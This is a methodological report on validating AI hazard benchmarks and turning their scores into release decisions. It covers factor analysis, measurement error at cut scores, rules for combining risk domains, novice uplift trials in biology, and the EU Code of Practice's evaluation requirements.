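Developers of frontier models rarely publish parameter counts, so Zhu's *One Capability or Many?* uses release date instead. Its data, as of July 6, 2026, come from Artificial Analysis, a leaderboard operator that runs every test itself. Of 421 model configurations, 96 had scores on all twelve benchmarks. Four benchmarks are "economic", meaning they imitate paid work: GDPval covers professional tasks, Terminal-Bench covers command-line work, and two tests from the τ-Bench family cover conversations in which a model has to use tools. None of them measures risk, but tests in a hazard domain raise the same question of whether the group captures anything beyond general capability.

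Every pair of benchmarks was positively correlated, with a mean correlation of 0.79. In a three-factor solution, the first factor accounted for 74.5% of the common variance, and release date explained about half of the variation in that factor. When Zhu regressed each benchmark on release date and repeated the analysis on the residuals, the first factor's share fell to 59.6%.

The drop of 14.9 percentage points has a 95% interval from −5.3 to 32.7, so the true drop could be zero. It also just missed the 15-point threshold that Zhu had set before the analysis, partly because of a misreading of Kearns's 41%. With one row per base model, the drop was 24.1 points. The direction is plausible, but 96 configurations are too few to tell how much of the general factor is a trend over time.

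Adjusting benchmark scores for release date also removes real progress. Newer models are better at hacking because their developers trained them better, not because they were released later. The adjustment shows whether two benchmarks give similar results for models from the same period, but it doesn't show that the improvement on both over time was an artifact.

### One factor, but better predictions from several

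The next test in Zhu's plan was whether the economic benchmarks form a factor of their own. They did not, because parallel analysis retained only one factor after the date adjustment. A three-factor solution did place all four economic benchmarks on the same factor, with loadings from 0.50 to 1.01. But a test of broad knowledge also loaded 0.69 on that factor and another coding test loaded 0.82, so the factor was not specific to the economic benchmarks.

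The predictive test gave a different result. Zhu withheld one economic benchmark at a time and predicted it from the other eleven, summarized either as a plain average or as three factor scores. Zhu re-estimated the factors for each split of the data so that the models being predicted did not influence them. With ridge regression, a linear method that shrinks coefficients to limit overfitting, the average explained 77% of the variance and the three factors explained 81%. On a scale where each benchmark has a variance of 1, using the factors instead of the average reduced the mean squared error by 0.037 (95% interval 0.019 to 0.055), or about a sixth.

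Both results can be correct because the tests have very different thresholds. Before the date adjustment, the second eigenvalue was 0.91, or 7.6% of the total variance of 12. Parallel analysis would have required 1.57, or 13%. A second dimension below that threshold can still improve predictions for the benchmarks that depend on it.

The nine benchmarks from the section on factor analysis reflect three correlated abilities, in hacking, biology and chemistry, but parallel analysis on their plain correlations found only one factor. Suppose an evaluator withholds one hacking benchmark. The average of the other eight explains 44% of its variance. The average of the two remaining hacking benchmarks and the average of the six others, used as separate predictors, explain 53%. Here the predictive test is right, and the structural test misses two abilities because they overlap so much with the first.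 Zhu also applied parallel analysis to the plain correlations, so it may have found too few factors.

The predictive result also has weaknesses. The factors could beat a plain average even if the benchmarks measured only one dimension, because some benchmarks may measure it better than others, and a weighted sum would then do better than an average. The advantage grew from 0.021 with two factors to 0.058 with four, which fits several dimensions somewhat better. But the advantage also depended on the prediction method. With random forests and gradient boosting, which combine many decision trees, the three factors did worse than the average, by 0.23 and 0.18. These methods predicted less accurately than ridge regression in both cases, and three inputs may be too many for them with 96 rows. However, Zhu's plan had not specified a method, so the choice of ridge regression came later.

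The gain is also not specific to economic work, since it averaged 0.048 on the eight other benchmarks. A single number can't capture all the structure in the twelve benchmarks, but the test doesn't show that the additional structure comes from the economic ones.

### A scale with one dimension by design

The Epoch Capabilities Index, published by the research organization Epoch AI, assumes a single dimension. Ho and colleagues describe the method in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025). Zhu reports that the paper places 38 benchmarks and 179 AI models on one scale. The method has the same form as the two-parameter logistic model, with whole benchmarks in place of items, so it can link models that were never tested on the same benchmark. Suppose every benchmark has a discrimination of 1. The oldest of three models scores 50% on an easy benchmark and a newer one scores 88%, which puts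 the newer model 2 units higher. On a hard benchmark, the newer model scores 50% and the newest scores 88%. The newest is then 4 units above the oldest, although they have no benchmark in common.

A single capability scale is useful for following progress over years in which benchmarks keep saturating. But fitting one dimension doesn't test whether one is enough. If an AI model is exceptional at hacking and average at everything else, its index will be near the average, and the hacking result will appear only as a residual. A developer might reasonably use such a scale to decide when a new model is enough of an advance over the last one to need a full set of hazard tests, but the scale can't replace those tests.

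It can, however, serve as the baseline against which a risk index has to prove its worth.

### Two tests for a risk index

Zhu proposes that anyone who introduces a benchmark should run both kinds of test. The structural test removes the date trend and checks whether the new benchmark separates from the general factor. The predictive test checks whether several factors from the existing benchmarks predict the new one better than their average does. For a risk index, the predictive test needs a change. A gain from several factors could come from any structure in the data, whereas the developer needs to know whether the hazard tests share something specific to the hazard. For a hacking index, the procedure could be:

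1. Build a general index from harmless benchmarks only. Choose the pool, the prediction method and the size of gain that would matter before looking at the results.
2. Regress every hazard benchmark on the general index and on release date. The residuals of the hacking benchmarks should correlate with each other, and more strongly than with those of the biology benchmarks.
3. Withhold one hacking benchmark, ideally one with a different author and a different scoring method. Predict it from the general index and release date, then add the other hacking benchmarks as predictors. Whole families of AI models should be left out of the fit, and the error on those families should fall.

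The results mean different things for different kinds of index.

| Result | Index of dangerous capability | Index of propensity or safeguards |
|---|---|---|
| Passes both tests | It captures a skill beyond general capability | It captures a distinct attribute, though perhaps not the intended one |
| Passes only the predictive test | It adds information, but the case for a separate construct is weak | The same, and a shared scorer is a likely alternative explanation |
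| Passes neither | A general index would rank this pool about as well | A good score is little evidence of safety |

An index of dangerous capability that passes neither test may still be worth having. A developer can use a general index to compare how capable models are, but not to determine whether a model can complete a particular attack. The results of both tests also depend on how developers trained the models in the pool. If none of them removed virology papers from the training data, virology scores will follow general capability closely. The first model trained without those papers will score lower on virology than its general capability would predict, and only a virology test will reveal the difference.

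As with family effects, the adjusted scores are for validation and should not enter the release decision. Suppose hacking skill and general capability are both standardized and correlate at 0.8. A large model with a general capability of 2.0 has an expected hacking score of 1.6, so if it scores 1.5, its residual is −0.1. A small model with a general capability of −1.0 has an expected hacking score of −0.8, so if it scores 0, its residual is 0.8. After adjustment, the small model looks more dangerous, although the large one is much better at hacking.

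## From a validated score to a release decision

Suppose a hacking index has passed every check so far: its total is reliable, its items fit one latent variable, and it provides information that a general capability index doesn't. The developer still has to choose the score at which to hold back an AI model and decide how far to trust a result just below it. Results from other hazard domains may also support the opposite decision. Nobody has yet shown that a high score correlates with any harm outside the test.

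### Error at the cut score

Suppose the index has a standard deviation of 10 in the model pool and a reliability of 0.90. Its standard error of measurement is then 10 × √0.10 ≈ 3.16 points. The developer holds back any model that scores above 70, and a new model scores 67, which is 3/3.16 ≈ 0.95 standard errors below the limit. If errors are normally distributed and every true score was equally plausible before the test (a flat prior), there is about a 17% chance that the model's true score is above 70. The standard error near 70 may differ from the average, depending on how many items have difficulties near that score.

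The flat prior is rarely quite right. If the pool averages 50 and the new model is an ordinary member of it, its high score probably includes some upward error. The best estimate is then 50 + 0.90 × 17 = 65.3, with a standard error of 3.0, and the chance of exceeding 70 drops to about 6%. But a release candidate is often the developer's most capable model so far. If evaluators expected 75 based on the trend over recent releases, with the same spread, the estimate would be 67.8 and the chance 23%. Evaluators who report such a probability should state their prior, since it changes the probability here by a factor of almost four.

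Classification consistency is the share of AI models that would get the same verdict from two equivalent versions of the test. A model with a true score of 67 scores above the cutoff of 70 on 17% of versions, so two verdicts agree with probability 0.83² + 0.17² = 0.72. For a model with a true score of exactly 70, they agree half the time.

The agreement rate across a whole pool of models can look far better than it should. If scores are normally distributed with a mean of 50, two versions of the index agree on 98% of models, mainly because most models score far from the limit of 70. Only 2.3% of models score above the limit on the first version, and the second version would hold back just 59% of those. A developer who reports only the 98% omits the 59%, which is more useful.

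Engineers who check parts against a tolerance often use a guard band, accepting a part only if it is within the limit by a set margin. To keep the chance of a true breach at or below 5% for every model it clears, the developer needs a margin of 1.645 × 3.16 = 5.2 points, so it clears only models that score below 64.8. A model that scores between 64.8 and 70 takes another test. If our model scores 67 again on fresh items, the standard error of its average is 2.2 points and the chance of a true breach falls from 17% to 9%, still above 5%.

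That margin covers only chance error. If better prompts and tools typically raise a model's score by 4 points over what the evaluators achieved, the clearance level should drop by another 4, to 60.8. Adding items would not correct this underestimate, because it is a bias and does not average out.

**Unequal costs.** The 5% in this example is arbitrary, and the developer can derive a better figure from the costs of the two possible mistakes. Let *p* be the chance that the true score is above the limit, *R* the cost of wrongly releasing a model and *H* the cost of wrongly withholding one. Releasing has an expected cost of *pR* and withholding one of (1 − *p*)*H*, so the developer should withhold when

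*p* > *H*/(*R* + *H*).

The next table applies this rule to the index, again with a flat prior.

| Cost of a wrong release, as a multiple of a wrong hold | Withhold if the chance of a true breach exceeds | Cut score for the observed result |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 70.0 |
| 4 | 20% | 67.3 |
| 9 | 10% | 65.9 |
| 99 | 1% | 62.6 |

A model with a score of 67 is released if a wrong release is four times as bad as a wrong hold, but held if it is nine times as bad. Choosing a 5% cutoff out of habit implicitly treats a wrong release as 19 times as bad. The formula treats all breaches as equally bad, which understates the case for caution when harm grows steeply above the limit. It also doesn't specify who should estimate *R* and *H*. The developer's own ratio is likely to be too low, because a delay mostly hurts the developer, while the harm from a release would fall mostly on other people.

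### Several domains and one verdict

Suppose the evaluators also have indices for biology and persuasion, and all three indices run from 0 to 1. A model scores 0.95 on biology and 0.20 on each of the other two. Its average is 0.45, which is below an overall limit of 0.50, even though its biology score is above a domain limit of 0.80.

Lowering the limit on the average is a poor fix. With three domains, the limit would have to be 0.80/3 = 0.27 to guarantee blocking every model that scores above 0.80 in any domain, and it would then also block a model with a harmless 0.30 in every domain. The geometric mean is popular in country rankings because one very low score pulls the total down. On a risk index, where high scores are bad, this lets a low score in one domain offset a dangerous score in another, and this model gets only 0.34. The quadratic mean (square the scores, average them, take the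 square root) gives large scores more influence. It gives this model 0.57, which is high enough to block it.

Most large developers already use some form of separate limits for each risk domain. These limits prevent low risk in one domain from offsetting high risk in another, which fits the view that no amount of safety in hacking makes up for help with a pathogen. An average or sum is better suited to estimating total expected harm, if its weights reflect severity and likelihood.

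The main objection to "any breach blocks" is that false alarms multiply. If a harmless model has a 5% chance of breaching each limit by chance, and the errors are independent, the chance of at least one breach among *k* domains is 1 − 0.95ᵏ. That is 14% for three domains, 40% for ten and 64% for twenty. A developer who adds hazards to the list out of caution ends up with a rule that stops most harmless models, and will be tempted to ignore it. (The increase is smaller if the errors are positively correlated, for instance because one strict judge scores all the domains.)

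The developer could raise every limit until the overall false-alarm rate is back at 5%, but this would make real breaches easier to miss. The next table compares three rules for ten domains. In the last column, the dangerous model's true score in one domain is 3 standard errors above the harmless model's.

| Rule | Chance of stopping a harmless model | Chance of missing the dangerous domain |
|---|---|---|
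| Original limits, one test | 40% | 9% |
| Higher limits, one test | 5% | 33% |
| Original limits, and a breach counts only if a second test repeats it | 2.5% | 17% |

Retesting works better than higher limits on both counts. The second test needs new items and independent errors, because a judge biased against one model would repeat its mistake. Retesting also favors release, since a dangerous model that scores low by luck never takes the second test. The objection is therefore a good reason to retest, but it gives little reason to return to an average.

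*Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues, 2025) proposes a more ambitious alternative to adding test scores, adapted from a method used in nuclear power and aerospace. Assessors trace the paths from an AI system's capabilities to harm in society, estimate the likelihood and severity of each harm in broad bands, often an order of magnitude wide, and record their assumptions. A workbook then combines the estimates into a report card. Assessors use benchmark results as evidence about a path, along with expert judgment and findings from earlier deployments.

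The bands are wide for a reason, but their width limits what a cut score can do. If the likelihood of an event is between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100, and the damage is between 10,000 and 100,000 units, the expected harm is between 10 and 1,000 units. A limit of 100 falls inside that range, so the bands can't show whether the hazard exceeds it. The method puts all hazards on a common scale, which a sum of benchmark scores cannot do, but nearly every step requires judgment.

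### A cheap test before an expensive one

False alarms matter much less if a breach leads to a closer look and not to a ban. METR's *AI Safety Framework for Pre-Frontier AI*, a template policy for developers whose models are behind the frontier, works this way. It treats a model as safe with respect to catastrophic risk if three conditions hold:

- The model scores below a limit on every one of several general benchmarks.
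- It scores below a limit on every one of several low-cost hazard benchmarks.
- Its developer has not specially trained it on chemical or biological data.

If any condition fails, the developer must do a much fuller evaluation. METR leaves the limits blank but gives reference scores. On ProtocolQA, a multiple-choice test about laboratory protocols, a human expert scores 79% and GPT-4o scores 57.4%. The limit should be significantly below both.

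A general capability index could replace the general benchmarks in the first condition, but it could not replace the other two conditions, because specialized training can greatly increase one dangerous skill while barely changing the index.

Suppose that 20 of 1,000 AI models have a dangerous capability, and that a screen flags 90% of these but also 20% of the harmless ones. It flags 18 dangerous models and 196 harmless ones, and clears 2 dangerous and 784 harmless ones. Only about 8% of the flagged models are dangerous, so a flag does not justify a ban. Of the cleared models, about 0.25% are dangerous, compared with 2% of all the models. Whether that is low enough for release depends on how severe the harm could be.

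The 90% figure is hard to estimate because evaluators need models already known to be dangerous, and for most hazards there are few of these. Even if a screen caught all ten known cases, its true miss rate could be as high as 26% (the upper 95% limit).

METR's template partly avoids this problem in the fuller evaluation, where evaluators try to show that the model cannot do tasks that the dangerous capability requires. Failure on such a task is strong evidence that the capability is absent, while success proves little. But the evaluators have to try as hard as a malicious user with the model's weights would, including fine-tuning it and giving it the best tools. Otherwise, the model may fail only because they didn't draw out its full ability. METR also has developers repeat the process after a fourfold increase in effective training compute and at least every six months.

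### Does the score predict harm?

A test has criterion validity if its scores predict an outcome that matters outside the test, called the criterion. The criterion for a university entrance exam might be later grades. For an index of biological risk, it would be attacks, but waiting for attacks to validate the index would be unacceptable. Researchers therefore need a substitute that is closer to harm than a benchmark but safe to study, such as how far novices get with harmless laboratory work that requires the same skills as an attack.

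*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest public trial of this kind. Between June and August 2025, 153 people with little or no laboratory experience worked alone in a real laboratory for up to 39 four-hour sessions. The researchers randomly assigned 77 of them to use the internet and leading language models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without safety classifiers, and the other 76 to use the internet only. The tasks modeled the steps for producing a virus from its genetic sequence. The core tasks, in order, were growing human cells, assembling two pieces of DNA and producing a laboratory virus. Staff who did not know a participant's group judged the results.

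Four people with language models (5.2%) and five with the internet only (6.6%) completed the core sequence. The ratio of the two success rates was 0.79, with a 95% interval from 0.24 to 2.62, so the result is compatible with language models greatly reducing the success rate or more than doubling it. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of about 40% and 19%. They estimate that, at rates as low as those observed, a trial of this size had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds.

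Other results were more favorable to the language models. In cell culture, 68.8% of participants succeeded with the models and 55.3% without (*p* = 0.059). After seeing the data, Hong and colleagues added an analysis that pooled the tasks. They estimated a ratio of about 1.4 for a typical task, with an interval from 0.74 to 2.62. Participants with language models were also ahead at 21 of 22 monitored steps. The trial therefore does not prove that the models gave no help.

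Hong and colleagues chose the language models for their high scores on biology benchmarks, including ProtocolQA. The trial therefore shows that high scores can occur with little or no measurable gain in finished laboratory work, which is a reason not to treat such a score as a measure of how dangerous a model is.

The trial does not test whether AI models with higher index scores help novices more, though a developer who relies on an index assumes they do. A larger sample would not fix this. Participants could switch freely among all the models, so the trial compares having them all with having none. To estimate how uplift (the gain from having an AI model) rises with the index, researchers would need separate groups for models with low, medium and high scores. Detecting a rise in success from 5% to 10% with 80% power takes about 430 people per group. Partial progress is a more sensitive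 outcome and would need fewer people, but it is a less direct measure of the harm.

Cheaper criteria can give a very different impression. *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, contrasts the wet-lab trial with a study in which nonexperts with a frontier model had 4.7 times the odds of writing a feasible protocol for recovering a virus. (The ratio of odds is larger than the ratio of success rates. If 20% succeeded without the model, 4.7 times the odds would mean 54% with it, or 2.7 times as many.) Someone with a written protocol still needs materials, technique and repeated checking to recover a virus. CSIS therefore recommends that evaluators specify an actor and a harmful outcome, then measure how much closer the AI model brings the actor to that outcome.

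*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) also compared novices' performance with and without a language model, but on computer-based tasks. Ten participants with backgrounds such as English or philosophy took written and multiple-choice tests over two months, and 47 with a scientific or technical background and some programming experience did coding and agent tasks. This kind of study measures whether people can get good answers from a model, which a benchmark run without people does not. However, the outcome is still a benchmark score, and evaluators also give several of the tests, such as the Virology Capabilities Test, directly to AI models. Agreement between the novices' scores and the models' own scores would be weaker evidence than agreement with laboratory results.

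**The trial does not settle current risk.** On November 6, 2026, Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, researchers from the nonprofit SecureBio and RAND, published *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, a reanalysis of the wet-lab trial's transcripts and notebooks. They looked at the step in which participants had to choose DNA fragments from a set of 17. Sixty people in the language-model group got as far as requesting materials, and the original analysis counted 56 of them as choosing correctly. Twelve of those 56 (21%) later produced the right DNA, which seemed to point to a lack of manual skill.

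But many of the 56 had requested several fragments, including the right ones. According to the notebooks, 27 of the 60 used wrong fragments in their last attempt and another four used a wrong assembly method. That leaves 29 who could have succeeded, so the laboratory success rate may have been as high as 12/29, or 41%. If all 60 had received correct advice and succeeded at that rate, about 25 would have produced the right DNA. That figure is probably too high, since the people who chose correctly may also have been better in the laboratory.

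Rodriguez and colleagues also report that 2026 models no longer make several of the mistakes that misled participants and that they handle poorly written prompts better, so uplift from current models could be considerably larger than in 2025. Hong and colleagues advise against using their result as a worst-case estimate. The trial left out acquiring materials and setting up a laboratory, which would make a real attempt harder, but people may have become more skilled with language models since.

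A developer therefore cannot use the 2025 result to decide that a given index score is safe. The result comes from one comparison with a wide interval, and newer models have overtaken the ones tested. The comparison is most useful as a template for trials that researchers repeat with the same tasks on each generation of models.

### Candidates outside the pool

Even a series of good trials would leave the developer with a prediction problem, because the next release candidate will often score higher than any model in the trials. Suppose researchers have measured uplift for ten AI models with a mean index of 40 and a standard deviation of 12, and that a straight line predicts uplift with a typical error *s* of 5 percentage points. For a new model at distance *d* from the mean, the standard error of the prediction is

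*s* × √(1 + 1/*n* + *d*²/((*n* − 1)V(*x*))),

where *n* is the number of models and V(*x*) the variance of their index scores. At an index of 40 the 95% interval is the prediction plus or minus 12 points. At 80 it is plus or minus 18.

Extrapolating beyond the tested models is risky because the relationship between score and outcome may not stay linear, as the formula assumes it does. For example, if an attack has ten independent steps that must all succeed, a model that succeeds at each step 50% of the time completes the attack in 0.1% of attempts. At 70% per step it completes 2.8%, and at 90% it completes 35%. Researchers whose pool ended at 70% would see an almost flat line and conclude that the score hardly matters, because they had tested no models in the range where success rises steeply.

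Prediction also fails when a candidate passes every item, because its score is then only a lower limit on its capability. Evaluators need harder items ready before that happens.

Publishing an index causes a different problem, because developers can then train models to score well on it, either deliberately or by choosing the training recipe with the best score. Suppose that true differences in a propensity for harm give the index a standard deviation of 8 points, and that training aimed at the test adds differences with a standard deviation of 6, unrelated to the propensity. The total standard deviation is √(64 + 36) = 10, and the correlation between score and propensity is 0.8. If a model scores 10 points safer than average, only 6.4 of those points are likely to reflect a safer model. Retesting would not expose this, since the training affects the score the same way each time.

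Forward validation is the first of three checks that help with these problems. The analyst fits the measurement model and sets the prediction rule using AI models released before a chosen date, freezes both, and predicts results for later releases. These results can come from an expensive hazard test outside the index or, occasionally, a trial with people. If the 95% intervals are right, about one in 20 later models should fall outside them. If the 20 models come from different families, five or more would fall outside by chance only about 0.3% of the time.

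Linking items keep the scale comparable when evaluators replace the rest of the test. Suppose five linking items had difficulties of −1, −0.5, 0, 0.5 and 1 logits in the old pool. In a new pool of stronger models, whose average ability the software again sets to 0, their difficulties are −1.6, −1.1, −0.6, −0.1 and −0.9. The first four have each dropped by 0.6, so the analyst adds 0.6 to the new models' abilities to return them to the old scale. The fifth has dropped by 1.9, probably because its answer leaked into training data or because developers practiced similar tasks. Including it would raise the average shift to 0.86 and overstate every new model's ability by about a quarter of a logit.

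Finally, evaluators can keep some items secret and compare a model's results on them with its results on published items that were equally difficult before publication. A model that does much better on the published items has probably benefited from their publication. Even with these checks, a score for a candidate beyond the range of the tested models is still an extrapolation, so the report should give the candidate's distance from the nearest tested model next to the score.

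### What the EU's Code of Practice requires

The EU's AI Act requires developers of general-purpose AI models with systemic risk to evaluate them. The European Commission released a code of practice on July 10, 2025, to help developers comply. CSET, a research center at Georgetown University, describes the code as voluntary. The Commission says developers can rely on the code's Safety and Security chapter to meet their duties for these models.

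*Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025) requires evaluations to have internal validity, external validity and reproducibility. Paskov, Berglund and Smith (2024) proposed these three standards, among others, for evaluations in the EU. Internal validity means that results are as accurate as possible within the test setting. The Code's examples of evidence include adequate sample sizes, statistical power, agreement between annotators, repeated runs under varied conditions, and steps to keep test data out of training. Reproducibility means that others can obtain consistent results with the same data, code and conditions.

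External validity comes closest to criterion validity. Under the Code's definition, evaluators must calibrate a test well enough that its results can serve as a proxy for the model's behavior outside the test. But the Code suggests only descriptive evidence, covering the test environment, its diversity, and how it differs from the real world. A developer could supply this without comparing a score with an outcome. The Code lists human uplift studies among its examples of evaluation methods but does not require them. None of its examples of evidence is a test of whether a score measures one construct, although it does mention controlling for confounding variables, which could include general capability.

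The Code is stricter about combining domains. It names four systemic risks that every signatory must assess: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; offensive cyber operations; and harmful manipulation. For each risk, the developer must define measurable capability tiers, including at least one that the model has not reached. The developer may proceed only if each of the risks and the overall risk are acceptable. An average across domains could contribute to the overall judgment, but it cannot replace the judgment on each risk.

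Developers also have to include a safety margin that allows for improvements in capability after the assessment, tests that failed to bring out a model's full ability, and safeguards that people may circumvent. A guard band based on the standard error of measurement would cover almost none of these, and the Code gives no number or formula for the margin.

The Code's rule for "similarly safe or safer" models resembles METR's screen. A developer can skip independent external evaluation for a given risk if, among other conditions, the new model scores no higher than a safe reference model on every relevant light-weight benchmark, within "a negligible margin of error". Suppose there are five benchmarks and the two models are equally capable. With no tolerance, the new model would pass all five by chance only 3% of the time. If each difference has a standard error of 1.5 points, a tolerance of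 3.5 points would let equally capable models pass 95% of the time, but a model that is truly 3.5 points stronger on one benchmark would pass that benchmark half the time. The Code also calls for a sufficiently wide safety margin against measurement error, which would make the test stricter, while a tolerance makes it looser. Only more precise benchmarks can satisfy both demands.

The EU began to enforce these duties in August 2026. Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* reports that the Commission's AI Office gained its powers over general-purpose models on August 2 and sent its first formal requests for information on August 29, some about safety, security and independent external evaluation. The lawyer Andreas Mätzler, in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, dates the requests to August 24. If the answers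 are insufficient, the AI Office can evaluate a model itself. It has also published a report on a workshop about the qualifications and independence of outside evaluators (the European Commission's *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models*) and asked experts for input on embedded evaluations (the Commission's *Call for participants*).
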